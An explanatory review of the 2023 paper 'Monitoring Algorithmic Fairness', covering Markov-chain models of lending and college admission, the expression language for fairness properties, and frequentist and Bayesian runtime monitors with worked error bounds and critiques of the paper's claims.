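# "Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness" (CAV 2023) by Henzinger, Karimi, Kueffner and Mallik

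## What does the paper measure, and what does it assume about the system?

*Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness*, by the computer scientists Thomas A. Henzinger, Mahyar Karimi, Konstantin Kueffner and Kaushik Mallik, is about detecting bias in an automated decision system while it is in use. All four worked at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria; Mallik, the corresponding author, has since moved to the IMDEA Software Institute in Spain. The paper appeared in the proceedings of CAV (Computer Aided Verification), a conference on mathematical methods for checking hardware and software, held in Paris in July 2023.

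Banks, courts and police forces use software trained on past data to help make decisions about people, and researchers have often found such software biased. Henzinger and colleagues construct monitors for such systems. A monitor is a program that reads a system's events one at a time and updates its output after each. Here the output is an interval, say 0.05 to 0.15, that estimates how much the system favours one group over another. The monitor needs no model of the system's internals, but its estimates depend heavily on an assumption about how the system's events follow one another.

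The approach belongs to runtime verification, which checks systems by observing them as they run. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) contrast this with model checking, where a program explores in advance every state that a model of the system can reach. A runtime monitor follows a single execution, so it can work without a model, but its verdict depends on the observations so far and may be inconclusive.

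Most research on algorithmic fairness intervenes earlier than monitoring does. Some methods remove bias from the training data, some reward fair decisions during training, and some correct the outputs of the finished model. Other work tries to prove that a trained model is fair before deployment. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* that such proofs are often infeasible for realistic systems, which contain complex learned components and accept a huge range of inputs. Their example of what monitoring could add is COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica, a news organisation, analysed its predictions from 2013 and 2014 in Broward County, Florida, and found that it wrongly labelled black defendants high-risk more often than white ones. A monitor running alongside the tool might have detected this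 bias sooner, but only after some defendants had received biased scores.

"Fairness" also has an older, qualitative meaning in verification. In that sense, a coin is fair if an endless series of tosses contains infinitely many heads and infinitely many tails, and no finite number of tosses can show whether it does. In the statistical sense used here, a coin is fair if about half the tosses come up heads. A finite record gives evidence about this, provided later tosses behave like earlier ones. To use that evidence, a monitor has to count and estimate, which the finite automata that conventional runtime verification relies on cannot do.

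### Lending and college admission as Markov chains

Every quantity the monitors estimate comes from a Markov chain, a process that moves between states and in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state.

In the first example, a bank lends to applicants from two groups, here called A and B. The chain begins in a start state and moves to A or B when an applicant arrives and their group becomes visible. From A, it moves to state YA if the bank grants the loan and to R if the bank refuses. From B, it moves to YB or R in the same way. After a granted loan, the chain moves to Z if the borrower repays and to D if the borrower defaults. Then it returns to the start state for the next applicant.

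Each group has its own "granted" state because the transition probabilities in a Markov chain depend only on the current state. If both groups shared one "granted" state, they would have to have the same chance of repayment. They can share a single "refused" state because nothing that happens after a refusal depends on the group.

Each move from one state to another has a fixed chance of happening, called its transition probability. The probability of moving from A to YA is group A's approval rate, which depends on both the bank's lending rule and the mix of people in group A who apply. The chain doesn't include credit scores or ages, so a harsher rule and a weaker pool of applicants would lower the approval rate in the same way.

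The second example is a college that announces a cutoff grade for its entrance examination. Applicants below the cutoff can spend money, for instance on private tuition, to reach it. To keep out unqualified applicants, the college can set the cutoff so high that reaching it costs them too much, but qualified applicants may then have to pay as well. In the chain, each applicant is either qualified (state G) or unqualified (state U). From G the chain moves to one of the states 0, 1, …, N, which represent how much the applicant invested.

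### What has to stay fixed, and what has to be visible

The chain has a finite set of states and a matrix M, whose entry M(i, j) is the probability of moving from state i to state j. The designer of the monitor knows the states but none of the entries. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state, and the entries never change.

As Henzinger and colleagues point out, this means that the decision-maker must not change over time. The applicants must not change either, because approval rates depend on who applies. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, describe how both can change: a bank may retrain its classifier on the data it has collected, and its earlier decisions may alter the population that later applies. The 2023 paper defends the assumption on the grounds that many machine-learned systems satisfy it and that it provides just enough structure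 to build a theory on. The 2025 paper, which shares two authors with the 2023 paper, says that assumptions of stable environments and populations often fail in real applications.

The assumption is still weaker than in the closest earlier work, by Albarghouthi and Vinitsky in 2019, whose monitors assumed that decisions concern people drawn independently from one fixed distribution. A Markov chain can model that case as well as sequences in which one event influences the next.

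The monitor must also see every state. Henzinger, Kueffner and Mallik call this setup "foundational" but "very basic" in their follow-up, *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness under Partial Observations* (2023). They say modelling a bank this way means the monitor sees all the features of every applicant, whereas a real monitor will often belong to a third party with only a partial view.

The coarse lending chain above, made up of groups, decisions and repayments, is still a Markov chain if applicants are independent draws from an unchanging population, because their hidden credit scores average out. It may no longer be a Markov chain if something hidden carries over from one applicant to the next, such as a lending budget that runs down over the month.

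### A notation for fairness properties

To tell a monitor what to estimate, the user writes a probabilistic specification expression (PSE), which is arithmetic over transition probabilities. The variable v(i, j) stands for the unknown probability of moving from state i to state j. Two rules generate every PSE, with the vertical bar meaning "or":

```
ξ ::= v(i, j) | ξ · ξ | 1 ÷ ξ
φ ::= κ | ξ | φ + φ | φ − φ | φ · φ | (φ)
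```

The first rule builds products and quotients of transition probabilities, which the paper calls monomials. The second combines monomials and constants κ by addition, subtraction and multiplication. Division appears only in the first rule, so a PSE can divide by a product of probabilities but not by a sum of them. The value of an expression φ on a chain M, written φ(M), is found by replacing the variables with the chain's true probabilities.

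Three of the paper's fairness properties are now one line each:

- Demographic parity: v(A, YA) − v(B, YB)
- Disparate impact: v(A, YA) ÷ v(B, YB)
- Social burden: 1 · v(G, 1) + 2 · v(G, 2) + … + N · v(G, N)

Demographic parity is the difference between the two groups' approval rates, ideally 0, and disparate impact is their ratio, ideally 1. If the bank approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, the difference is 0.2 and the ratio is 1.5.

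Neither number is enough to show whether the bank is acting unfairly. Baumeister and colleagues give the standard warning that if men and women apply to a university's departments in different proportions, the overall admission rates can look biased even when every department treats the two alike. Henzinger and colleagues leave the choice of fairness measure to other literature and provide a way to estimate whichever one the user picks.

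Social burden is the expected cost that qualified applicants pay to meet the cutoff, ideally 0, and it does not compare groups. The idea comes from *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018), which defines it slightly differently. Milli and colleagues count the minimum a qualified person would need to spend to be accepted, whether or not the person spends it, while the admission chain records the money that applicants actually invest. If a very high cutoff leads qualified applicants to give up and spend nothing, their burden rises under the 2018 definition, and Milli and colleagues prove that it can never fall as the cutoff goes up. In the chain, those applicants land in state 0 and add nothing to the total, so a college that priced out every qualified applicant would have a monitored burden of 0, the value that is supposed to be fair.

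The authors acknowledge that their notation covers group fairness, which compares rates of outcomes between groups, but not individual fairness, which requires similar people to receive similar treatment. They also note that it cannot express how often the chain visits a state, and that it lacks logical connectives and absolute values, which they expect to be easy to add.

What a PSE can express also depends on how the modeller defines the chain's states. The simpler lending chain has one state for each group, so group A's approval rate is a single transition probability, which a PSE can represent as one variable. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025), an extended version of the work, includes a lending chain that moves straight from the start to states combining group and credit score, such as "group A, score 3". In that chain, computing group A's overall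 approval rate requires dividing by the total probability of all the group A states, and the PSE grammar does not allow division by a sum.

### Equal opportunity and the applicants who were refused

Demographic parity counts everyone who applies. A bank might object that it is supposed to tell good borrowers from bad ones, and that the fair comparison is among people who would repay. Equal opportunity makes that comparison. It is the difference between the two groups' approval rates among people who would repay, ideally 0:

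P(granted | A, would repay) − P(granted | B, would repay)

No transition in the lending chain has either of these probabilities. The chain reveals the decision first and the repayment afterwards, and after a refusal it reveals no repayment at all. Henzinger and colleagues therefore turn the condition around with Bayes' rule. For group A:

P(granted | A, would repay) = P(repays | A, granted) · P(granted | A) ÷ P(would repay | A)

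The two factors in the numerator are transition probabilities, from YA to Z and from A to YA. The denominator is the share of *all* group A applicants who would repay if they got a loan, including those whom the bank turned away. Call it c₁, and call the matching share for group B c₂. Equal opportunity then becomes a PSE:

v(YA, Z) · v(A, YA) ÷ c₁ − v(YB, Z) · v(B, YB) ÷ c₂

The paper assumes that c₁ and c₂ are known constants. This is a large assumption, because they cannot be determined from the monitored events and have to come from another source. The repayment rate among all applicants includes those who did not get a loan, and nobody observes whether they would have repaid.

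Here is an example with invented figures, which are not from the paper. Suppose the approval rates are 0.6 in group A and 0.4 in group B, the repayment rate among approved borrowers is 0.9 in both groups, and the overall repayment rates are 0.8 in group A and 0.6 in group B. Group A's term is 0.9 × 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.675, and group B's is 0.9 × 0.4 ÷ 0.6 = 0.600. The gap is 0.075 in favour of group A.

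Now suppose the user believes that group B's overall repayment rate is 0.5. Group B's term becomes 0.36 ÷ 0.5 = 0.720 and the gap becomes −0.045, so the bank appears to favour group B. The gap becomes negative when the assumed rate drops below about 0.533, so an error of seven percentage points is enough to reverse the result. More data would not help, since a longer run would only narrow the interval around the wrong number.

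Nobody could detect the mistake from the data either. With these approval and repayment figures, group B's overall rate could lie anywhere from 0.36, if no refused applicant would have repaid, to 0.96, if all of them would have. Group A's could lie anywhere from 0.54 to 0.94. The equal-opportunity gap could therefore be anywhere from about −0.43 to 0.63. The observed events barely narrow it further, so the two constants determine where the estimate falls in that range.

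The outcome is visible only when the decision is positive, which researchers call the problem of selective labels. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that computing the equal-opportunity gap from accepted applicants alone also fails, because everyone in that sample was accepted and the gap is therefore always 0. The paper's own method uses a second model to predict the missing outcomes, but that model's errors distort the measured gap, and the distortion grows as the bank rejects more people. Demographic parity avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on whether applicants repay.

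Much of the fairness literature avoids this problem because, as Cano and colleagues observe, the classical machine-learning setting assumes that whether an applicant would repay becomes known whatever the bank decides. The 2023 paper is more realistic, since its chain does not reveal whether refused applicants would have repaid, but its equal-opportunity monitor is only as accurate as the two numbers the user enters.

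### The monitoring problem

The user supplies the set of states, a PSE φ over those states, and a number δ between 0 and 1, which is the allowed chance of error. The monitor must read one long path of the unknown chain M and, after each event, output an interval that contains φ(M) with probability at least 1 − δ. The confidence is 1 − δ, and the estimation error is half the width of the interval. A monitor for demographic parity could meet this requirement by always outputting the interval from −1 to 1, so its usefulness depends on how fast the estimation error shrinks. A user who wants a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the gap is at most 0.1, can get one from a standard hypothesis test.

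The target φ(M) is a fixed property of the chain, not a tally of the decisions already made. The paper's abstract blurs this a little when it describes the estimate as how biased the system was "on that run until that point in time". If the bank has so far approved 55 of 100 applicants from one group and 48 of 100 from the other, the difference in the record is exactly 0.07, with no statistical inference needed. The interval is for the difference between the underlying approval rates, estimated from those 200 decisions as a sample.

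Henzinger and colleagues solve two versions of the problem, which differ in what is random in "probability at least 1 − δ". In the frequentist version, it is the observed path, one of many that the same fixed chain could have produced. In the Bayesian version, the transition probabilities are random, and the user chooses a prior distribution for them, which is then updated using the observed path.

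## How does the frequentist monitor work, and when is its interval right?

The frequentist monitor estimates the chain's transition probabilities by counting. For a coin, it counts tosses and heads, then outputs the fraction of heads with a margin of error on either side. In a Markov chain, each visit to a state works like a toss of that state's own coin. A PSE that combines several probabilities is harder to estimate, so the monitor uses the observed events to build a single sequence of independent samples whose mean equals the value of the whole PSE. It then puts one margin of error around the average of those samples.

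The worked numbers that follow apply the published formulas at 95% confidence (δ = 0.05). They do not appear in the papers themselves.

### From visits to samples

For each variable v(i, j) in the PSE, the monitor records a 1 whenever the chain moves from state i to state j, and a 0 whenever it moves from i to any other state or stays in i, unless j is i itself. On the path 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 3, the chain's moves from state 1 are to states 2, 1 and 2, so the record for v(1, 2) is 1, 0, 1. Under the Markov assumption, these entries are independent draws from the same distribution.

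To estimate a sum or a difference, the monitor adds or subtracts the records entry by entry. For demographic parity, it pairs the first applicant from group A with the first from group B, then the second with the second, and so on. Each pair gives one sample, which is 1 if only the group A applicant got a loan, −1 if only the group B applicant did, and 0 if both or neither did. If the approval rates are 0.6 for group A and 0.4 for group B, the samples have a mean of 0.2, which is the demographic parity gap.

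To estimate a product such as v(i, j) · v(i, k), where j and k are different states, the monitor takes the two factors from separate visits to i. A single visit cannot lead to both j and k, so multiplying factors from the same visit would always give 0. Factors from separate visits are independent, so the mean of their product equals the product of their means. Each sample of the product therefore uses two visits.

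Equal opportunity multiplies probabilities that belong to different states, so it doesn't need this trick. But each sample requires an applicant and an approved borrower from each group, so the rarest of these limits the number of samples. If 1,000 people apply from each group and the bank approves 600 from A and 400 from B, the monitor can form only 400 samples.

### Counts in place of a queue

If group A's applicants arrive faster than group B's, unpaired A results accumulate, and storing them in order could take unlimited memory. Henzinger and colleagues avoid this by using the fact that randomly reshuffling independent, identically distributed draws doesn't change their distribution. The monitor can therefore discard the order and keep only the number of visits to each state and the number of times each relevant move followed.

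Suppose 30 applicants from group A are waiting to be paired with applicants from group B, and the bank approved 18 of them. When an applicant from group B arrives, the monitor draws a 1 with probability 18/30 and a 0 otherwise, then removes that result from its counts. If several variables share a source state, the monitor draws a next state instead of a separate 0 or 1 for each variable, so that it never counts one visit as two different moves.

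Because the reshuffling is random, two copies of the monitor can output slightly different intervals for the same record of decisions. The confidence level covers both the monitor's random draws and the randomness of the path, but an auditor who wanted to reproduce a result exactly would have to save the random seed.

### How wide the interval is

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of independent samples is likely to stray from their mean. It needs to know only how many samples there are and the range in which they must fall. If there are k samples and the range has width w, the estimation error is

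ε = w · √( ln(2/δ) ÷ 2k )

The monitor outputs the average of the samples plus or minus ε. Halving the error takes four times as many samples.

The paper illustrates its counters with a coin that has come up heads 36 times in 67 tosses. Here w is 1, and the formula gives 0.54 ± 0.17, which is consistent with either a fair coin or a heavily biased one. Demographic parity samples run from −1 to 1, so w is 2. Reducing the error to 0.1 takes 738 pairs, and 1,000 pairs reduce it to 0.086.

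Monitoring equal opportunity takes much more data. With overall repayment rates of 0.8 and 0.6, the two constants widen the range to 1/0.8 + 1/0.6, or about 2.9. The 400 samples from the example above then give an error of about 0.20. If the true gap were 0.075, the interval would typically include 0, even if both repayment rates were known exactly.

These intervals are conservative because Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the samples, not their variance. With approval rates of 0.6 and 0.4 and 1,000 pairs, the usual normal approximation would give an error of about 0.043, half as large as Hoeffding's. But unlike Hoeffding's inequality, the approximation has no guarantee for a finite sample.

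The paper's Theorem 3 turns the formula round for PSEs without division. It gives a number of visits to each relevant state after which the error is at most ε:

n · w² · ln(2/δ) ÷ 2ε²

Here n is the size of the PSE, the number of arithmetic operations in it. The factor n accounts for products that use up several visits per sample. Demographic parity has one operation, a subtraction, so the theorem gives the same 738 as before. Finding a similar bound for expressions with division remains an open problem.

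For social burden, the monitor uses more samples than necessary, and Theorem 3 gives an even larger number. Suppose applicants can invest any whole amount from 0 to 10. Each sample is one applicant's investment, so it cannot exceed 10. But the algorithm, as printed, computes the range by letting every transition probability vary independently between 0 and 1, as if one applicant could make all ten nonzero investments at once. The computed maximum is therefore 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55. To get the error down to 0.5, the monitor needs 22,318 qualified applicants, whereas with the true range it would need 738. Theorem 3 multiplies 22,318 by the 19 operations in the expression to get about 424,000, although the algorithm needs only one visit per sample.

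### Division and the cost of computing

The procedure so far is the paper's Algorithm 1, which handles only PSEs without division. For the others, Algorithm 2 rewrites the PSE as φa + φb ÷ φc, where none of the three parts contains a division, and runs a copy of Algorithm 1 on each part with a third of the allowed chance of error, δ. It then combines the three intervals by taking the most extreme values they permit. The chance that at least one of the three is wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances, so it stays within δ. According to Theorem 1, the resulting monitor solves the frequentist problem for every PSE.

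For disparate impact, φa is 0 and the other two parts are the groups' approval rates. Suppose the monitor has seen 1,000 applicants from each group and the observed rates are 0.4 and 0.6. Each rate has a margin of error of 0.049, so the ratio could be as low as 0.351 ÷ 0.649 or as high as 0.449 ÷ 0.551. The monitor outputs an interval from about 0.54 to 0.81 around the observed ratio of 0.67. This interval includes 0.8, a threshold that often appears in work on disparate impact, so a user could not yet be sure that the ratio was below it.

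The rewriting can expand a PSE with n operations to a size of order n²2ⁿ, because multiplying out a product of brackets doubles the number of terms with each two-term bracket. Algorithm 1 uses time and memory quadratic in the size of its input, so in general it needs time and memory of order n⁴2²ⁿ per event (Theorem 2). If the PSE has at most one division, not counting division by constants, both are only of order n². All the fairness properties in the paper's examples meet this condition.

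### One sequence or separate intervals

*Fairness-Aware Programming* (Albarghouthi and Vinitsky, 2019) lets programmers attach a fairness requirement to a decision-making function in Python. The software estimates each probability in the requirement with a separate interval, then adds up the errors and the chances of failure. In one simulation, the requirement was that qualified women receive a high salary at no less than 0.9 times the rate of qualified men. The true ratio was about 0.7, and the software needed about 8,000 decisions to report a violation with 85% confidence.

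Henzinger and colleagues argue that using separate intervals loses too much accuracy as expressions grow. They plot the ratio of the two methods' errors for sums of transition probabilities out of one state, with the overall δ fixed at 0.05. The advantage of their method grows with the number of terms and does not depend on the length of the run. They conclude that their method is "always at least as accurate" as the earlier one, and repeat the claim in the 2025 extension.

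"Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness" argues against separate intervals partly because they ignore dependence between terms. Two probabilities of leaving the same state for different destinations cannot add up to more than 1, but the upper ends of their separate intervals can. The paper's printed algorithm also ignores this limit, as it would give the sum a range from 0 to 2. For a sum of ten such terms, the printed formulas make the separate method's error about 1.27 times the algorithm's. If the algorithm used the true range of 0 to 1, the factor would be 12.7.

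The claim that pairing "always" does better is wrong for demographic parity. Pairing does do better when the groups are the same size. With 1,000 applicants in each, it gives a margin of error of 0.086, while separate intervals, each allowed half the total chance of being wrong, give 0.094. But Algorithm 1 forms a new sample only when it has an unused visit for every term. With 1,000 applicants from group A and 9,000 from group B, it still has only 1,000 pairs, and the other 8,000 applicants don't narrow the interval.

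| Applicants (A and B) | Error with pairing | Error with separate intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 1,000 | 0.086 | 0.094 |
| 1,000 and 9,000 | 0.086 | 0.062 |

Computing a separate interval for each group gives a narrower result once the larger group has about 1.43 times as many applicants as the smaller. Fairness monitoring often concerns minorities, so imbalances of this size are likely to be common. The paper's monitor for disparate impact avoids this problem because Algorithm 2 estimates the two rates separately and uses every applicant.

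This comparison applies the same version of Hoeffding's inequality to both methods. Albarghouthi and Vinitsky print a looser version that doubles each error, although they note that a tighter one is available. With their constants, pairing would give the narrower interval however unequal the groups were. Their intervals are also wider because they allow for continuous checking. This is a stronger guarantee than the 2023 paper offers, and the paper's comparison omits it.

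### Right at each time, or right at all times

The 2023 monitor has a pointwise guarantee, which means that at each time, its interval is right with probability at least 1 − δ. A time-uniform guarantee is stronger, because it means that with probability at least 1 − δ, the interval is right at all times.

The pointwise guarantee is enough for someone who checks the monitor once, on a date chosen in advance. A regulator who watches continuously and intervenes the first time the interval excludes 0 needs a stronger one, because if the bank is fair, a single wrong interval would cause a false alarm. Twenty independent checks, each with a 5% chance of error, would produce at least one error 64% of the time. A monitor's successive intervals share most of their data, so the chance of at least one error grows more slowly, but the pointwise guarantee puts no useful limit on it.

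If the monitor runs forever, its pointwise interval is certain to miss the true value at some point. In *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, Henzinger and colleagues prove this with a fair coin whose tosses count as +1 or −1, so the true mean is 0. After t tosses, the interval extends √(2 ln(2/δ) ÷ t) on either side of the average. By the law of the iterated logarithm, a classical theorem about random sums, the average keeps returning to distances of about √(2 ln ln t ÷ t) from 0. Since ln ln t grows without limit and ln(2/δ) stays fixed, the average eventually lies too far from 0 for the interval to include it.

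"Eventually" can mean a very long time, since at δ = 0.05, ln ln t exceeds ln(2/δ) only after e⁴⁰ tosses, or about 2 × 10¹⁷. Hoeffding's bound is also loose, which gives some protection in shorter runs. If a bank approves half the applicants in each group, the chance that the interval misses the true gap at 1,000 pairs is roughly 1 in 8,000 by the normal approximation, far below the permitted 1 in 20. A pointwise monitor might therefore run for a long time without a false alarm, but its guarantee does not cover this.

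The 2025 extension adds a monitor with a time-uniform guarantee. It uses the same samples and changes only the error formula, which becomes, apart from a provision for the very first samples,

ε = (1/k) · √( 1.064 · w²k · [ 2 ln(π ln(w²k) ÷ √6) + ln(2/δ) ] )

For demographic parity at 1,000 pairs, this gives an error of about 0.19, compared with 0.086 for the pointwise version. The formula comes from stitching, which divides time into blocks of geometrically increasing length and limits the error within each block. The simpler alternative gives every moment its own share of δ, with shares that shrink fast enough to add up to δ. Stitching divides δ among fewer events because there are far fewer blocks than moments.

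The extension describes the improvement over the simpler method as exponential, but this refers to how the bounds grow over long runs. At practical lengths the difference is small. The table shows the errors for demographic parity, with shares of δ in the simpler method that shrink in proportion to 1/k²:

| Pairs | Pointwise | Time-uniform, simpler method | Time-uniform, stitching |
|---|---|---|---|
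| 100 | 0.272 | 0.518 | 0.575 |
| 1,000 | 0.086 | 0.190 | 0.189 |
| 100,000 | 0.009 | 0.023 | 0.020 |

The time-uniform bound also closes a gap in the argument for the pointwise one, because it holds for every number of pairs at once and therefore for a random number. Hoeffding's inequality assumes a sample size fixed in advance, but the number of pairs after 10,000 events is random. It depends on which groups the applicants come from and on the bank's decisions. A granted loan takes an extra step in the chain, so a run with many approvals contains fewer applicants. The 2025 proof defines the number of samples as a random variable but still applies Hoeffding's inequality to it. The inequality justifies the interval after exactly 1,000 pairs, whenever that happens, but does not by itself justify the interval after exactly 10,000 events. In a long lending run the effect is probably small, since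 the number of pairs varies little in proportion to its size.

In a separate line of work, *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) derives a time-uniform guarantee from a betting game. A hypothetical sceptic starts with one unit of money and repeatedly bets that a system's decisions will differ between two groups, setting each stake before seeing the next pair of decisions. If the system is fair, her wealth does not grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. The auditor can therefore check after every decision and declare the system unfair as soon as the sceptic's wealth reaches 20 units.

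Chugg and colleagues compared the betting test with the common practice of running an ordinary test on each new batch of data until one finds unfairness. On credit and census data, the repeated tests raised false alarms far more often than their nominal rate. Correcting them for repetition lowered the rate but made them slower than the betting test at detecting real unfairness. The betting test also stays valid if the model or the population changes, as long as the gap between the groups remains 0, so it does not need the fixed probabilities that the Markov chain monitors assume. It tests whether a gap exists, or exceeds a chosen tolerance, but does not output an interval for the gap's size.

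## How does the Bayesian monitor work, and what does its interval mean?

The Bayesian monitor starts from a prior, the distribution the user chose for the unknown transition probabilities. After each event, it applies Bayes' rule to get a posterior, the distribution of those probabilities given everything observed so far. It then outputs the posterior mean of the PSE with a margin of error on either side.

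### A prior that behaves like earlier data

For most priors, computing the posterior mean requires numerical integration, which would be slow to repeat after every event. Henzinger and colleagues avoid this by requiring a matrix beta prior. Each row of the transition matrix contains the probabilities of moving from one state to each possible next state. Under a matrix beta prior, the rows independently follow Dirichlet distributions, which are standard distributions over lists of probabilities that add up to 1. *MAP segmentation in Bayesian hidden Markov models* (2020) describes independent Dirichlet rows as the most common choice of prior for an unknown transition matrix.

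The user supplies a parameter θ for each pair of states. For a row with probabilities p₁, …, pₖ, the prior density is proportional to

p₁^(θ₁ − 1) · p₂^(θ₂ − 1) · … · pₖ^(θₖ − 1)

If the chain has left this state c₁ times for the first destination, c₂ times for the second, and so on, the probability of those moves is p₁^c₁ · p₂^c₂ · … · pₖ^cₖ. Bayes' rule multiplies this probability by the prior density, so the exponents add. The result is another Dirichlet distribution, with parameters θ₁ + c₁, …, θₖ + cₖ. After each move, the monitor updates the distribution by adding 1 to a single parameter.

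For a coin, a uniform prior has the parameters 1 and 1. After 36 heads in 67 tosses, the parameters become 37 and 32, and the posterior mean for heads is 37/69, or 0.536. The prior has the same effect on this mean as one extra head and one extra tail.

The paper requires every parameter of the prior to be at least 1. This rules out the Jeffreys prior, a common default with parameters of 1/2, which *Predictive Bayesian selection of multistep Markov chains* (2017) mentions as an alternative to the uniform prior. Setting every parameter to 1 gives a uniform distribution over all transition matrices, which favors low approval rates in the lending chain. Under this prior, each of the chain's eight states is equally likely to follow state A, although only "granted" and "refused" can. The prior mean for group A's approval rate is therefore 1/8, and the prior probability that the bank approves more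 than half of the group is less than 1%.

*MAP segmentation in Bayesian hidden Markov models* avoids this problem by placing Dirichlet distributions only on possible transitions. The worked figures below do the same, so "uniform" means uniform over each approval or repayment rate. The choice of prior makes little difference after 1,000 applicants. If 600 of them are approved, the posterior mean is 0.600 when the prior leaves out the impossible transitions and 0.596 when it includes them.

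### From a PSE to an interval

The monitor first expands the PSE into a weighted sum of monomials (products and quotients of transition probabilities). The posterior mean of a sum is the sum of the posterior means, so the monitor can compute the posterior mean of each monomial separately.

*On the sub-Gaussianity of the Beta and Dirichlet distributions* (Marchal and Arbel, 2017) gives a closed formula for the mean of a product of powers of Dirichlet probabilities. The formula accounts for the dependence between probabilities in the same row, so the Bayesian monitor can use the counts alone, without taking factors from separate visits.

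It does not even have to evaluate the whole formula after each event. By the paper's Lemma 1, when the chain moves from state a to state b, the new mean of a monomial is the old mean multiplied by

(c(a, b) + d(a, b)) ÷ c(a, b) · c(a) ÷ (c(a) + d(a))

Here c(a, b) is the prior parameter plus the number of earlier moves from a to b, and c(a) is the sum of c(a, b) over all destinations b. Similarly, d(a, b) is the exponent of v(a, b) in the monomial, and d(a) is the sum of the exponents of all variables that start from a. If the 68th toss of the coin is a head, the factor is 38/37 · 69/70, and the mean rises from 37/69 to 38/70. If it is a tail, the first fraction is 1 and the mean falls to 37/70.

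To find the margin of error, a second copy of the procedure computes the posterior mean of the squared PSE. For demographic parity, the square is

v(A, YA)² − 2 · v(A, YA) · v(B, YB) + v(B, YB)²

which is again a sum of monomials. The variance is the mean of the square minus the square of the mean. The running text of the paper prints this formula without the square on the second term, which for the coin would give a variance of about −0.245, an impossible value. The pseudocode in Algorithm 4 has the formula right.

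Chebyshev's inequality then turns the variance into an interval. For any distribution with a finite variance, the probability of a value lying more than k standard deviations from the mean is at most 1/k². Setting this to δ gives an estimation error of

ε = √( variance ÷ δ )

At 95% confidence, that is about 4.47 standard deviations. Theorem 4 establishes that the resulting monitor solves the Bayesian version of the monitoring problem.

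A PSE with division can delay the monitor's first output, because the mean or variance of the quotient can be infinite if a rate in the denominator might be extremely close to 0. For disparate impact with a uniform prior, the monitor outputs nothing until the bank has approved at least two applicants from group B, and it always has an output after that. Unlike the frequentist monitor, the Bayesian monitor makes no random draws, so the same record and prior always give the same interval.

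By Theorem 5, the monitor needs time and memory of order n² per event for a PSE of size n that is already a sum of monomials, as all the paper's fairness examples are. Otherwise it has to multiply out the brackets, and the time and memory rise to order n²2ⁿ. The frequentist monitor is fast on a different set of expressions. It is better suited than the Bayesian monitor to a long product of brackets without division, but less suited to a sum of several ratios of transition probabilities. Such a sum is already a sum of monomials, but it contains too many divisions for the frequentist monitor to process quickly.

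### What Chebyshev's inequality costs

A Bayesian interval for the coin can be computed from the paper's formulas, though the paper doesn't report one. With a uniform prior and 36 heads in 67 tosses, the posterior has a mean of 0.536 and a standard deviation of 0.060. Chebyshev's inequality then gives an error of 0.27, compared with 0.17 for the frequentist monitor. A normal approximation to the same posterior would give about 0.12. To reduce the Chebyshev error to 0.17, the user would need a prior equivalent to roughly 115 tosses of a fair coin, more than the 67 real tosses.

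The Bayesian interval widens quickly at higher confidence because its error is proportional to 1/√δ. At 99% confidence, the interval for the coin is 0.536 ± 0.596, which includes every possible value. The frequentist error rises only to 0.20.

Henzinger and colleagues write that the Bayesian monitor converges faster than the frequentist one if the prior agrees with the true model with high probability. They do not prove a rate, because that would require knowing how the variance changes as the path grows, which they leave open for PSEs in general. For a single probability, this change is easy to work out. With a uniform prior, 497 visits are always enough to bring the error down to 0.1 at 95% confidence, whereas 185 are enough under Hoeffding's inequality. Over long runs, the Bayesian interval for one probability is narrower than Hoeffding's only if the probability is below about 0.10 or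 above about 0.90, where the variance is small.

The Bayesian monitor compares more favourably for larger expressions. The table gives estimation errors at 95% confidence, using uniform priors for the Bayesian monitor and the approval and repayment rates from the earlier frequentist examples.

| Quantity and data | Frequentist monitor | Bayesian monitor | Normal approximation to the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
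| Coin, 67 tosses | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Demographic parity, 1,000 from A and 1,000 from B | 0.086 | 0.098 | 0.043 |
| Demographic parity, 1,000 from A and 9,000 from B | 0.086 | 0.073 | 0.032 |
| Disparate impact, 1,000 from each | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Equal opportunity, 1,000 from each | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

The Bayesian monitor does not pair applicants, so the extra 8,000 from group B narrow its interval. It also uses the variance of the whole expression, whereas the frequentist monitor uses only the range. This makes the biggest difference for social burden. With investments from 0 to 10, the Bayesian monitor needs at most about 2,000 qualified applicants to reach an error of 0.5, while the frequentist algorithm as printed needs 22,318.

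Chebyshev's inequality makes some of the intervals wider than necessary. Henzinger and colleagues cite a paper by Marchal and Arbel only for its formula for the means, but its main theorem shows that the tails of a Dirichlet probability shrink much faster than Chebyshev's bound. The theorem gives an error of 0.16 for the coin and 0.061 for demographic parity with 1,000 applicants from each group. It does not carry over directly to ratios, because dividing by a probability that might be close to 0 can produce very large values. Chebyshev's inequality works for every PSE with finite variance.

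### What the interval claims

Suppose the monitor outputs an interval from 0.10 to 0.30 for the demographic parity gap at 95% confidence. This means that, given the prior and the observed events, the gap lies in that interval with probability at least 0.95. Henzinger and colleagues call this a confidence interval to match the term used for the frequentist monitor, but acknowledge that "credible interval", the usual Bayesian term, would be more appropriate.

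The Bayesian guarantee concerns the one observed run, and its probability comes from the prior. A frequentist guarantee is about how often the procedure succeeds over repeated runs, though people often read frequentist intervals as if they were Bayesian.

The Bayesian claim holds for every possible path, so it still holds whenever a regulator who checks continuously decides to stop, even if the regulator stops because the interval has just excluded 0. If a regulator monitored many banks whose true approval rates followed the prior, the interval at the time of stopping would miss the true gap for at most 5% of the banks it stopped monitoring. A pointwise frequentist guarantee does not provide this. But the Bayesian claim is not time-uniform either, because the chance of at least one miss during a run can exceed 5%.

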